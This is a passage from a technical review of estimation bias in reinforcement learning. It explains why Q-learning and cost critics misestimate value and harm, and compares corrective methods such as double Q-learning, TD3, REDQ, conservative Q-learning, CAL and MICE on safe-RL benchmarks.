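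Ben-Haim offers this as an alternative to Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, which requires a prior. But after selection, raw estimates violate the assumption that true harms are centred on them. In the 20-policy example, a raw estimate of 2.4 has a robustness of 1.6 against a limit of 4, which suggests a 95 percent chance of staying within the limit. After shrinkage, the posterior mean is 3.7 and the chance falls to 66 percent.

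Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, argues that info-gap theory is a simple case of Abraham Wald's much older maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case. He also objects that it examines only values near the estimate, so it cannot handle severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be far from the truth.

Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, replies that info-gap and worst-case analysis answer different questions. Worst-case analysis requires a meaningful worst case, and scientists may be unable to put a confident limit on the error in, for example, long-range climate models. Info-gap can still measure how much error a decision tolerates, and if that amount is large, the analysis is not merely local.

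This defence works only if the developer can tell what counts as a large robustness. A robustness of 2 is reassuring when the stated uncertainty is realistic, but means little when a harm model has to score answers unlike any it was fitted on. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) raise similar concerns in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, a review of ecological applications, including sensitivity to the initial estimate and arbitrary choices about how to represent errors. They found that these applications focused almost entirely on uncertain parameters and usually ignored the possibility that the model's structure was wrong.

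Newer methods combine a target with a set of distributions. *Robust satisficing* accepts somewhat worse performance on the data so that results deteriorate slowly as conditions move away from the data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) presents it as a way to avoid the excessive caution of worst-case optimization. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) instead aims to control how often actual outcomes miss the target, which is closer to what a hard limit requires than controlling the average.

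### What caution costs

Pessimistic bounds reject many safe options. In the population from which the 20 policies came, 16 percent of policies have a true harm below 4. When a limit of 4 applies to the posterior mean, 8 percent pass, but only about 0.11 percent pass when it applies to a 95 percent posterior bound. The bound rejects more than 99 percent of the policies that truly meet the limit. Halving the noise would raise the share that passes under the bound to 2.6 percent.

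Little-studied policies fail disproportionately often. A familiar policy with a true harm of 5 might have 400 test results, while a new one with a true harm of 4 has a single result with a noise standard deviation of 1. The new policy has the lower raw estimate 84 percent of the time. With k = 1.96, the Bonferroni value for two options, it has the lower pessimistic bound only 19 percent of the time.

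Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an "innovation dilemma", in which a new technology looks better than the existing one but could bring more unpleasant surprises. He argues that the choice should depend on whether the existing technology is good enough. Always deciding by the lower bound leaves this out, and can keep a harmful but familiar system in use.

In constrained training, using a pessimistic bound also lowers reward. If the limit on average harm is 0.10 and the uncertainty is 0.02, a developer who uses k = 1.64 has to bring estimated harm down to 0.067. The multiplier λ is the reward lost per unit of tightening, so tightening the limit by 0.033 lowers reward by roughly 0.033λ. The loss is larger if λ rises steeply as the limit tightens, which may happen when the only way to reduce estimated harm further is to refuse harmless requests.

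Using a pessimistic bound does not always reduce performance much. Duchi and Namkoong compared their robust method with ordinary training in three experiments. In classification problems, the robust method predicted rare categories more accurately and common ones slightly less accurately. They also show that the method can lose some efficiency when the ordinary model is already correct.

When new tests are possible, rejecting an uncertain option may be the wrong response. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that algorithms which can collect new data usually favour uncertain actions to learn about them, which is the opposite of pessimism. A developer can do this in a simulation or a small supervised trial and still require a pessimistic bound before release. Option C would meet the limit of 4 with k = 1.64 if its standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.3 while its estimate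 stayed at 3.5. If the uncertainty comes entirely from independent labelling noise, this reduction would take about 11 times as much data.

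## How does Q-learning compound the error, and what corrects it?

Q-learning estimates the value of an action partly from the highest estimate among the actions that could follow it. That highest estimate is too high on average, and later updates carry the excess back to earlier actions, so a modest error can grow many times larger. Some remedies use a second estimate to check the first, and others lower the estimates. Most leave some bias, often toward values that are too low.

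An *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected total of discounted future rewards if an agent takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, starts with arbitrary estimates of these values. Each time the agent takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′, the algorithm moves the estimate toward a target:

> target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
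>
> new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α (target − Q(s, a))

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, γ is the discount factor and α is a step size between 0 and 1. If the current estimate is 10, the reward is 1, the best next action has an estimated value of 12 and γ is 0.9, the target is 11.8. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises to 10.18.

When Q-learning minimizes costs, it uses the lowest estimate instead of the highest. Nearly all the experiments below measured rewards, so their results show overestimated value rather than underestimated harm.

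### From one update to the next

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias of a single update. Suppose all n actions in s′ have the same true value, and the estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest error then averages

> ε (n − 1)/(n + 1)

and the target is too high by γ times this amount. Because the bias shrinks when the actions differ in value, Thrun and Schwartz expected more of it in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, than in board games, where few moves are.

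The next update starts from estimates that are already too high. Take ten equally good actions in every situation, a discount factor of 0.9, and fresh normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 in each round of updates. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54. If every estimate is already too high by B and each round replaces it with its target, the new bias is 0.9 × (B + 1.54). Starting from zero, the bias is 1.4 after one round, 2.6 after two and 9.0 after ten. It settles where another round no longer changes it:

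> B = 1.54 × γ/(1 − γ) = 1.54 × 9 ≈ 14

If every action causes 2 units of harm per step, the true total is 20, but the estimate settles at about 6. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 increases the multiplier from 9 to 99 and the bias to about 150.

As in a single choice, a correlation of 0.75 between the actions' errors would halve the bias in the example, to about 7. The example assumes that new errors keep appearing, which can happen in a neural network because adjusting it for one situation also changes its estimates for others. If the algorithm instead stores each value separately in a table and gradually reduces the step size, the noise averages out and Q-learning eventually finds the correct values, though this can take an extremely long time.

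In the example, every action's value is too high by the same amount, so the agent still ranks the actions correctly. But with a limit of 10 on future cost, an agent whose true cost is 20 would appear to comply.

Thrun and Schwartz also showed how the bias can ruin the ranking. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that. The true value should fall by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal. But if the highest error averages e, the estimated value one step back is γ(1 + e). When this is above 1, staying away from the goal has a higher estimated value than approaching it. With five actions and ε = 0.1, e is 0.067, so learning should fail if γ is above 0.94. In their simulation of a robot with five actions, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible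 reward was 1.

### One estimate selects, the other evaluates

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two sets of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and training them on separate experiences. Each update proceeds as follows:

1. Choose at random which set to update, for example Q_A.
2. Find the action a* with the highest Q_A value in the new situation s′.
3. Move Q_A(s, a) toward the target r + γ Q_B(s′, a*).

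The errors in Q_B did not influence the choice of a*, so if Q_B is unbiased, its estimate for a* is right on average. But a* is not always the best action, so the target tends to be below the best action's value. The algorithm swaps the roles of Q_A and Q_B when it updates Q_B.

This removes the gap between the estimate and the true value of the chosen action, but not the regret from choosing the wrong one. If ten actions are equally good, no choice is wrong, so the bias is zero. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options spaced one unit apart, the remaining bias would be −0.32, equal in size to the average regret.

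Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on roulette. The agent could make any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away, which ended the game with a payoff of zero. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the right decision is to walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were between $22.63 and $22.67 with one schedule of step sizes, and between $9.58 and $9.64 with another in which the step size shrank more slowly. Q-learning overestimated all the bets by nearly the same amount, but this was still harmful because it did not overestimate the value of walking away. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster and showed no significant underestimation.

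The remaining underestimate can be large in other tasks. Van Hasselt also used a three-by-three grid in which each step before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability. The true value of the starting square is about 0.36. Wagenbach and Sabatelli repeated the test in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022), where Q-learning's estimate was 14.4 too high and double Q-learning's was 7.2 too low. In van Hasselt's version, double Q-learning found much better policies than Q-learning even though its value estimates were not much more accurate. An agent's good behavior is therefore weak evidence that its estimate of future harm is correct.

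Reducing the noise can work as well as changing the algorithm. With a constant step size of 0.05, Wagenbach and Sabatelli brought ordinary Q-learning's error on the grid down to about 0.1. However, they tuned the step size on a problem whose answer they knew. In a pole-balancing task with a neural network, they instead lowered the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.97, which cut the overestimate from 1,459 to 3.5 without making the agent perform worse. A large drop is expected, because the multiplier γ/(1 − γ) falls from 999 to 32. But lowering the discount factor also gives less weight to later harm. Harm 100 steps ahead gets 90 percent of its full weight at the higher discount factor and only 5 percent at the lower one.

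Double Q-learning splits its data equally between two sets of estimates. In *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning*, Peer, Tessler and colleagues (2021) found that an equal split is usually not the best. For two options with normal errors and more than ten observations of each, they proved that the mean squared error is lowest when less than half of the data is used for choosing and the rest for evaluating. Choosing needs less data because a few observations are enough to find a clearly better option, and it hardly matters which of two nearly equal options is chosen. Their method divides the data among several estimates, uses one to choose and averages the others to evaluate. The bias is still negative, but it shrinks as the number of estimates grows.

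### The lower of two critics

A robot that controls the force on each joint has infinitely many possible actions, so an algorithm cannot compare them one by one. *Actor-critic* methods instead train a second network, the policy or actor, to choose actions that the value network, or critic, scores highly. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that, under some basic assumptions, this training also overestimates values, even though it takes no explicit maximum.

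Double Q-learning helped only partly in this setting. The two critics learned from the same stored experiences and used each other's estimates as targets, so their errors were not independent. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used the lower of the two estimates:

> target = r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

Here a′ is the action the policy would take in s′, plus a little random noise. Both critics move toward this target, and the policy learns to raise Q₁. This rule, *clipped double Q-learning*, is part of the TD3 algorithm, which also updates the policy less often than the critics.

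Fujimoto and colleagues trained TD3 with and without the rule on four simulated robots. The table shows average scores from ten runs of a million steps each.

| Robot | Lower of two critics | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

The rule made a large difference for three robots and none to speak of for the fourth.

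The remaining bias can be upward or downward. For an action fixed in advance, the lower of two independent, unbiased estimates with normal errors is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low. But training the policy to find high estimates pushes the bias upward, and taking the lower estimate corrects less if the critics make the same mistakes. Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimates far preferable to overestimates. The policy seeks out overestimated actions but avoids underestimated ones, so underestimates seldom spread to other estimates.

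### When a bias helps

Using more than two estimates allows a developer to adjust the bias. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, the algorithm keeps K sets of estimates, takes the lowest one for each action, and then picks the action for which this lowest estimate is highest:

> target = r + γ max over a′ of [ min over i of Q_i(s′, a′) ]

With K = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, extended Thrun and Schwartz's formula to this case. If n actions are equally good and all errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the bias of one update is

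> γε(1 − 2t), where t = 1/(1 + 1/K) × 2/(2 + 1/K) × … × n/(n + 1/K)

Repeating the update with fresh errors multiplies this by 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the bias settles at these values:

| Number of estimates (K) | Two actions | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.2 | +12.8 |
| 2 | −1.0 | +7.2 |
| 3 | −4.5 | +2.9 |
| 4 | −6.6 | −0.1 |
| 8 | −10.5 | −6.3 |

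With one estimate and ten actions, the bias is 12.8 instead of 14 because uniform errors have no extreme values. Four estimates nearly remove the bias for ten actions but cause a large underestimate for two actions, so no single number of estimates suits every task. Dividing a fixed dataset among more estimates also makes each one noisier, which increases the remaining bias.

Removing the bias isn't always best for learning. Lan and colleagues built a small task in which the agent first goes right or left. Going right ends the episode with a reward of zero. Going left leads to eight actions with very noisy rewards, which average +0.1 in one version of the task and −0.1 in the other.

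When the noisy rewards averaged +0.1, so that left was the better choice, ordinary Q-learning learned to go left fastest. Maxmin Q-learning with two to eight estimates moved toward the same policy more slowly, and double Q-learning underestimated the noisy actions so much that it settled on a worse one. When the rewards averaged −0.1, all the methods learned to go right, and double Q-learning was the fastest. These results are averages over 5,000 runs.

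When an agent overestimates an action's value, it tends to try the action and can correct the error from the resulting data, but it tends to avoid actions it underestimates, so those errors can persist. Fujimoto and colleagues see this as an advantage of underestimation, because the errors do not spread when the agent avoids the actions. Lan and colleagues point out that underestimation can also prevent the agent from discovering a good option. Which effect matters more depends on whether the uncertain actions are good or bad and whether the agent can try them without serious harm. Correcting an estimate by experience is a poor plan if trying the action could injure someone, and it is impossible if the agent learns only from a fixed dataset.

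The best number of estimates, K, can also change during training. *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* (Wang, Lin and Zhang, 2023) showed that with a fixed K, the bias may switch between positive and negative because the networks' errors change. Its algorithm regularly compares the estimates with the returns the policy achieves and adjusts K accordingly. The comparison requires new measurements, which are easy to get in a simulator but not when the outcome is a serious accident.

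A simpler idea is to subtract the bias directly. Van Hasselt noted that this is difficult because the size of the bias depends on the number of actions and on unknown distributions. Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024), in *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*, average several estimates and subtract an adjustable penalty. If the values are in a table, the penalty is the same for every action. It must shrink to zero over time for the algorithm to reach the correct values. Adjusting the penalty lets the developer control the bias more finely than adding or removing whole estimates, but the developer still has to choose the penalty's size.

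### Random pairs from a larger ensemble

In Maxmin Q-learning, adding estimates reduces the noise but also shifts the bias toward underestimating value. *Randomized ensembled double Q-learning*, or REDQ, separates the two effects. It typically trains ten critics, and for each update it picks two at random and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. The policy learns to raise the average of all ten.

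*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proved that if the critics' errors are independent, average zero and have the same distribution, the expected bias of an update depends only on how many critics the algorithm draws. Drawing more critics lowers the estimate, and drawing enough turns an overestimate into an underestimate. The total number of critics affects only the noise in their average.

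REDQ makes 20 updates for every step the robot takes. This lets it learn more from the same experience, but also gives it more opportunities to pass errors on. In tests with four simulated robots, Chen and colleagues compared it with MBPO, which learns a model of the environment and uses it to generate artificial experience. REDQ's average score was 1.4 times MBPO's halfway through training and 1.1 times at the end.

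Chen and colleagues also compared the critics' estimates with the actual returns. REDQ had a small, nearly constant underestimate for most of training. When they made 20 updates per step with a standard two-critic algorithm, the average bias fluctuated, and the bias differed widely between actions. They argue that this variation matters as much as the average, because only an uneven bias changes which action the agent picks. A steady bias is also easier to handle under a limit on harm, since a developer who has measured it can adjust the limit by the same amount.

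### Lowering values where data are scarce

The critics in an ensemble can all overestimate an action that never appears in their data. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot discover this by trying the action. Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested adding artificial training examples with low values where data are sparse. *Conservative Q-learning* pursues a similar aim by adding a term to the usual training objective:

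> minimize β ( E_policy[Q] − E_data[Q] ) + ½ E_data[(Q − target)²]

The first average is over actions that the policy would take and the second is over actions in the data. The new term pushes down the values of actions the policy prefers and pushes up the values of actions that are common in the data, with a strength of β. If the values are in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

> Q(s, a) = target − β ( π(a | s)/π_data(a | s) − 1 )

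where π is the policy and π_data gives the frequency of each action in the data.

Suppose there are two actions, and the policy takes the first 90 percent of the time, but that action makes up only 10 percent of the data. A single update lowers the first action's value by 8β and raises the second's by 0.89β, so the average value under the policy falls by 7.1β. If the policy matches the data, the penalty is zero.

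In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that if β is large enough and the data include every action the policy might take, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The estimated values of individual actions can still be too high. Unlike the pessimistic bounds discussed earlier, the method needs no separate estimate of uncertainty, but its guarantee depends on the choice of β. With more data, a smaller β is enough.

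Conservative Q-learning helped most when the data came from several policies of different quality. On a one-legged robot with a mix of random and expert data, it scored 110.5 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, and the best of five other methods scored 11.1. With expert data alone, it scored 109.9 and the best alternative scored 110.3. Kumar and colleagues compared predicted and actual returns on three tasks. Conservative Q-learning underestimated the return on all three, while methods that took the lowest estimate from an ensemble still tended to overestimate it.

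The underestimate grows as the policy moves away from the data, which can be a problem if the data are mostly poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested conservative Q-learning on two robots with different mixtures of random and expert data, and the algorithm's performance fell as the random share increased. A good policy has to differ from mostly random data, but the penalty discourages it from doing so.

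### Larger and more accurate networks

The robot scores above date from 2018 to 2021 and come from small networks. Fujimoto and colleagues used two hidden layers with 400 and 300 units, and Chen and colleagues used two with 256 each. Researchers still use the lower of two critics' estimates, for example in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on TD3. But the old scores don't show how much a large, well-regularized network would gain from the same correction.

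A more accurate network needs less correction, since the bias is proportional to the size of the errors. This advantage can disappear if the agent also plans further ahead. In the example with ten equal actions, reducing the errors to a tenth lowers the bias from 14 to 1.4, but raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 at the same time brings it back to about 15.

### Costs need the higher estimate

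For rewards, the lower of two estimates is the cautious one. For costs it is the reckless one, because a low estimate of cost means little harm. A developer who copies the rule for rewards into a cost critic without changing the sign makes the underestimate of harm worse. The cautious target for a cost critic is

> target = c + γ max( C₁(s′, a′), C₂(s′, a′) )

where c is the immediate cost and C₁ and C₂ are two estimates of the total future cost.

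A fixed policy with a true cost of 2 per step and a discount factor of 0.9 has a true total cost of 20. If two critics have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 in each round, using the lower estimate leads to a total of about 14.9, and using the higher one leads to about 25.1. With a limit of 18, using the lower estimate would therefore approve a policy that is over the limit. Taking the lowest of more critics would make the underestimate worse, with ten critics giving a total of about 6.

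Taking the lower estimate also favors actions whose cost is poorly known. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the expected minimum of several estimates falls as their variance rises. This steers the policy toward well-understood actions when the estimates are of reward, but toward poorly understood ones when they are of cost. Suppose one action has a true future cost of 20 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a true cost of 22 and errors with a standard deviation of 6. The lower of two estimates averages 19.7 for the first and 18.6 for the second, so the more harmful action looks safer. The higher of two averages 20.3 for the first and 25.4 for the second, which ranks them correctly.

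The higher of two estimates may still be too low when the policy searches for actions with low estimated harm. With ten equally harmful actions, a true total of 20 and the same uniform errors as in the Maxmin table, a single critic's estimate settles at 7.2. Using the higher of two critics raises it to 12.8, and using the lower reduces it to 5.9. A developer would need about four critics to remove the bias in this case.

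Other methods need similar changes. REDQ should use the higher estimate from each random pair of cost critics. Conservative Q-learning should raise the estimated cost of actions the policy prefers and lower it for actions common in the data. In double Q-learning, one set of estimates picks the action with the lowest cost and the other still evaluates it. A developer who records every cost as a negative reward can keep all the original rules, because a lower value then means more harm, as with −25 compared to −20.

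## What happens when an agent learns its own estimate of future cost?

The agent tends to underestimate the cost and then exceed its limit. Researchers have measured this error in several algorithms by running the policy many times and adding up the actual costs. Methods that raise the estimates also reduce violations. A stricter limit might do the same, but none of the studies compares the two directly.

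### Why errors in cost do more damage

As Wu and colleagues argue, a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, but training compares a cost critic's estimates with a fixed limit. If a cost critic scores every policy 5 points too low and the limit is 10, a policy with a true cost of 14 gets an estimate of 9 and passes. In general, if the estimate is b below the true cost C, then

> C − b ≤ d is the same condition as C ≤ d + b

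so a uniform underestimate of b has the same effect as raising the limit by b.

The same error moves λ in the wrong direction, and the effect builds up over updates. With a limit of 10, a true cost of 10.5, an estimate of 9.5 and a step size of 0.01, λ falls from 1 to 0 in 200 updates when it should rise to 2.

Small errors matter more than they may seem to, because critics usually estimate discounted costs while people set limits per episode (one complete attempt at a task). Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, convert one into the other:

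> critic's limit = episode limit × (1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ))

where T is the number of steps. Their navigation tasks have 400 steps, a discount factor of 0.975 and a limit of 10 per episode, so the critic's limit is 1.0. If costs occur at a steady rate, an underestimate of just 0.3 lets through three extra units of cost per episode.

Some agents depend on their critic more than others. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from data that the current policy has just collected, so they can compare observed costs with the limit. *Off-policy* algorithms also reuse data from earlier policies, so they need far fewer new episodes, but they usually rely on the critic to estimate whether the current policy meets the limit.

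### An upper bound from several critics

Wu and colleagues first studied SAC-Lag, which combines soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm, with the multiplier λ. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the estimate was far too low and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

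Wu and colleagues' method, CAL, makes two changes. The first is to train four to six cost critics and replace the single estimate with a pessimistic bound, the critics' average plus k standard deviations. If six critics give 7, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 11, the average is 9 and the standard deviation is 1.3. The bound is 9.6 with k = 0.5 and 11.6 with k = 2, so if the limit is 10, the policy passes with k = 0.5 and fails with k = 2. Wu and colleagues used k = 0.5 for every task except one, where they used 0.8. This is mildly pessimistic. Even if the standard deviation measured the error correctly and the errors were normally distributed, a bound with k = 0.5 would be at least as high as the true cost of a fixed policy only 69 percent of the time.

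The second change, the *augmented Lagrangian*, makes the penalty respond immediately when the bound crosses the limit:

> effective λ = max(0, λ + κ(cost bound − d))

With λ = 1, κ = 10 and d = 0.10, a bound of 0.16 raises the effective λ to 1.6, and a bound of 0.05 lowers it to 0.5. This adjustment keeps the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit. As new data accumulate around the policies that matter, the critics' estimates move closer together and the margin shrinks, so the policy can use more of the harm allowance without exceeding it.

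Wu and colleagues observed this on two tasks, one with a one-legged robot (Hopper) and one in which a robot must press the right button while avoiding obstacles (PointButton2). The critics' disagreement fell toward zero and the bound approached the measured cost. But early in training on PointButton2, the bound did not exceed the measured cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare in that task and therefore hard to learn.

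They tested CAL on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, and on simulated robots with speed limits, averaging over six runs. CAL reached the same reward as the best on-policy methods with far less data and fewer violations. Changing its settings had these effects:

| Change to CAL | Result |
|---|---|
| k = 0 | Many more violations; final policies exceed the limit on PointButton2 and CarButton1 |
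| Larger k | Lower cost, but eventually lower reward too |
| κ = 0 | Large swings in performance, with worse reward and more violations |
| Very large κ | Reward improves slowly |
| More critics | Generally lower cost, with the clearest benefit on a harder task |

They also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids on behalf of advertisers with target returns. The test covered 47,244 advertisers over four weeks, and the policy could change only once a week. In the last week, CAL missed the targets at a rate of 17.3 percent, compared with 19.5 to 23.1 percent for four other methods. Its advantage was much larger in advertisers' total payments, which it was trying to maximize and which were more than twice those of the best alternative.

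Li and colleagues retested CAL in simulated traffic and compared it with SAC-Lag and their own method, COX-Q. COX-Q estimates the whole distribution of future costs instead of just the average, and restricts exploration when it could increase cost. The table counts collisions, departures from the road and serious rule violations in 2,000 test episodes per scenario:

| Scenario | SAC-Lag | CAL | COX-Q |
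|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 196 | 193 | 103 |
| Intersection | 53 | 24 | 14 |
| T-junction | 81 | 36 | 21 |

CAL more than halved the number of unsafe events in two scenarios but made almost no difference in the third. Li and colleagues trained each method only once, and the methods differ in more than their cost estimates. They allowed only about two unsafe events in 2,000 episodes, and every method exceeded that limit.

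The right amount of pessimism also depends on the task. Wu and colleagues updated CAL's networks 20 times per step in most tasks. Li and colleagues updated them once per step, because with rare, all-or-nothing costs the higher rate quickly made the policy too cautious.

### Adding cost near remembered hazards

On-policy algorithms also underestimate future cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied two of them in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) keeps each policy update small and checks its predicted effect on cost. *PID Lagrangian* adjusts λ according to the size, accumulated total and rate of change of the violation. Gao and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with average discounted costs over 1,000 episodes and found consistent, substantial underestimates in several environments.

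An algorithm like CPO compares observed cost with the limit and uses the critic mainly to predict which policy changes would raise or lower cost, so a uniform error in the critic cannot explain violations. An underestimate can cause violations if it is larger for some states than for others, for example if the critic underestimates cost most when the agent drives close to an obstacle.

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, MICE, targets such places. It keeps a memory of recent states in which the agent incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar states in memory and calculates an added cost:

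> added cost = √(sum of similarities), with similarity = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

A state identical to a remembered one has a similarity of 1 to it. At a distance of 0.03 the similarity is about 0.53, and at 0.1 it is only 0.09, so the added cost is concentrated very close to known hazards. The cost critic then learns from the target

> target = actual cost + β × added cost + γ × estimated future cost

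To avoid overcorrecting, MICE compares its estimates with the costs observed along recent paths. If ε is the estimate minus the observed total and α is the step size, the new weight is

> new β = max(0, γⁿ(β − αε / added cost))

where n counts the updates. Take β = 1, α = 0.1 and an added cost of 0.5. Leaving aside the factor γⁿ, an estimate that is 2 too low raises β to 1.4, and one that is 2 too high lowers it to 0.6. The factor γⁿ makes the correction fade out, which Gao and colleagues need for their proof that the estimates converge to the true values. With γ = 0.99, it falls below 0.01 after about 460 updates, whether or not the critic still underestimates cost by then.

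Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four robots with speed limits, using a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and six runs per method. MICE had far fewer violations than the standard algorithms, with similar or better reward. On the speed-limited robots, it stayed within the limit throughout training. MICE's cost estimates were higher than those of the other methods, and the average error of its estimates approached zero.

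They also tried using the higher of two cost critics' estimates, the reverse of TD3's rule of using the lower of two value estimates. On two navigation tasks, this reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlated errors in the two networks. MICE estimated costs more accurately and had fewer violations. Developers still use the simpler approach. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) screens actions with the highest of four cost estimates, so that a single low estimate cannot make an action look safe, but describes this as a heuristic.

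### When no new data can correct the critic

Agents trained with CAL and MICE keep collecting data, so they can discover that an action has a higher cost than expected, which an agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot do. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case by keeping the policy close to the recorded behavior and using a pessimistic estimate of cost.

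The method first trains a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, to imitate the actions in the dataset. It then trains a simpler policy, with a penalty for departing from that model. The training objective raises the estimated cost of actions the policy favors, and the safety check uses an upper bound on cost, equal to the average of four critics' estimates plus two standard deviations. The policy learns only to increase reward when this bound is well below the limit, and only to reduce cost when it is well above. In between, training combines the two goals and removes the part of each goal's update that works against the other.

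The table shows results for four simulated robots. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest total in the dataset and 1 is the highest. The numbers in brackets are costs as a multiple of the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation.

| Robot | Imitation of all the data | BCQ-Lag | CPQ | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 (4.36) | 0.99 (8.40) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.88 (0.89) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98 (19.04) | 1.06 (63.94) | 0.71 (14.70) | 0.86 (0.00) |
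| Hopper | 0.76 (12.14) | 0.81 (14.92) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.79) |
| Walker2D | 0.78 (5.38) | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.74 (0.30) |

BCQ-Lag adds a multiplier λ to an offline method that stays close to the data, and CPQ deliberately overestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions. Only Guo and colleagues' method met the limit on all four robots. Staying close to the data cannot fully explain that result, since imitating the data led to costs of 4 to 19 times the limit. Overestimating cost did not guarantee success either, as CPQ failed badly on HalfCheetah and earned very little reward on two other robots.

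It is hard to tell how much the ensemble bound contributed. The ablation studies varied the cost limit and the strength of the tie to the data, but not k. The results also include the policies' final costs, but no comparison with the critics' estimates.

The theory does little to limit how large the error can be. Guo and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most the cost of the recorded behavior plus a term that grows as the policy diverges from that behavior. With γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1 per step and a divergence of only 0.01, that term is at least about 1,400, even though the total discounted cost can't exceed 100.

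### Would a stricter limit do the same?

A stricter limit can fully correct a uniform underestimate. Likewise, if the critics' standard deviation is the same for every policy, using CAL's upper bound is equivalent to lowering the limit by k standard deviations. Correcting the critic can work better than a stricter limit only if the critic's errors vary across policies.

Suppose a robot has three possible routes and a cost limit of 10:

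| Route | True cost | Estimated cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| B | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 12 |

The robot chooses B, which exceeds the limit. The limit would have to be below 8 to exclude B, but that would also exclude A and leave only C. If the critics disagree about B, an upper bound could exclude it and keep A, which earns 8 more points than C.

The clearest test would be to train SAC-Lag with several stricter limits, find the limit that gives the same true cost as CAL, and compare the rewards. Wu and colleagues didn't run this test. Their result for k = 0 shows that some extra caution was necessary on two tasks, but a lower limit might have provided it.

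Gao and colleagues came closer by replacing MICE's added cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three versions earned less reward than MICE, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Gao and colleagues conclude that MICE does more than make the agent cautious. But adding a constant to the cost can be very different from modestly tightening the limit. If the constant applies at every step, as MICE's added cost does, a constant of 3 could add 3,000 to the cost of a 1,000-step episode when the limit is 25, so no policy could appear to comply. Gao and colleagues also tried limits of 0, 15 and 25, but only for MICE.

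The theory behind MICE treats the added cost as a stricter limit. If I is the expected total of the weighted added cost, the worst-case guarantee for MICE is the same as for CPO with the limit lowered from d to d − I. Unlike a fixed reduction in the limit, I is larger for policies that pass near known hazards.

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested stricter limits but didn't measure the critics' errors. With a limit of 0.5, the average costs of CPO and another on-policy algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, fell to 0.5. With a limit of zero, both still had some violations. The paper also tested negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian barely changed. So a stricter limit can work at some levels, but at others it can fail or greatly reduce reward. We can infer little from this experiment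 about the effect of lowering a limit from, say, 25 to 20.

He and colleagues searched for an extra cost function and eventually eliminated violations in their test environments, while earning about as much reward as the standard algorithms. They attribute this partly to the extra cost giving more frequent signals, since the original cost appears only after the agent has done something unsafe. MICE's added cost also gives the agent a signal before it reaches a hazard, so it could reduce violations even if the critic had no bias to correct.

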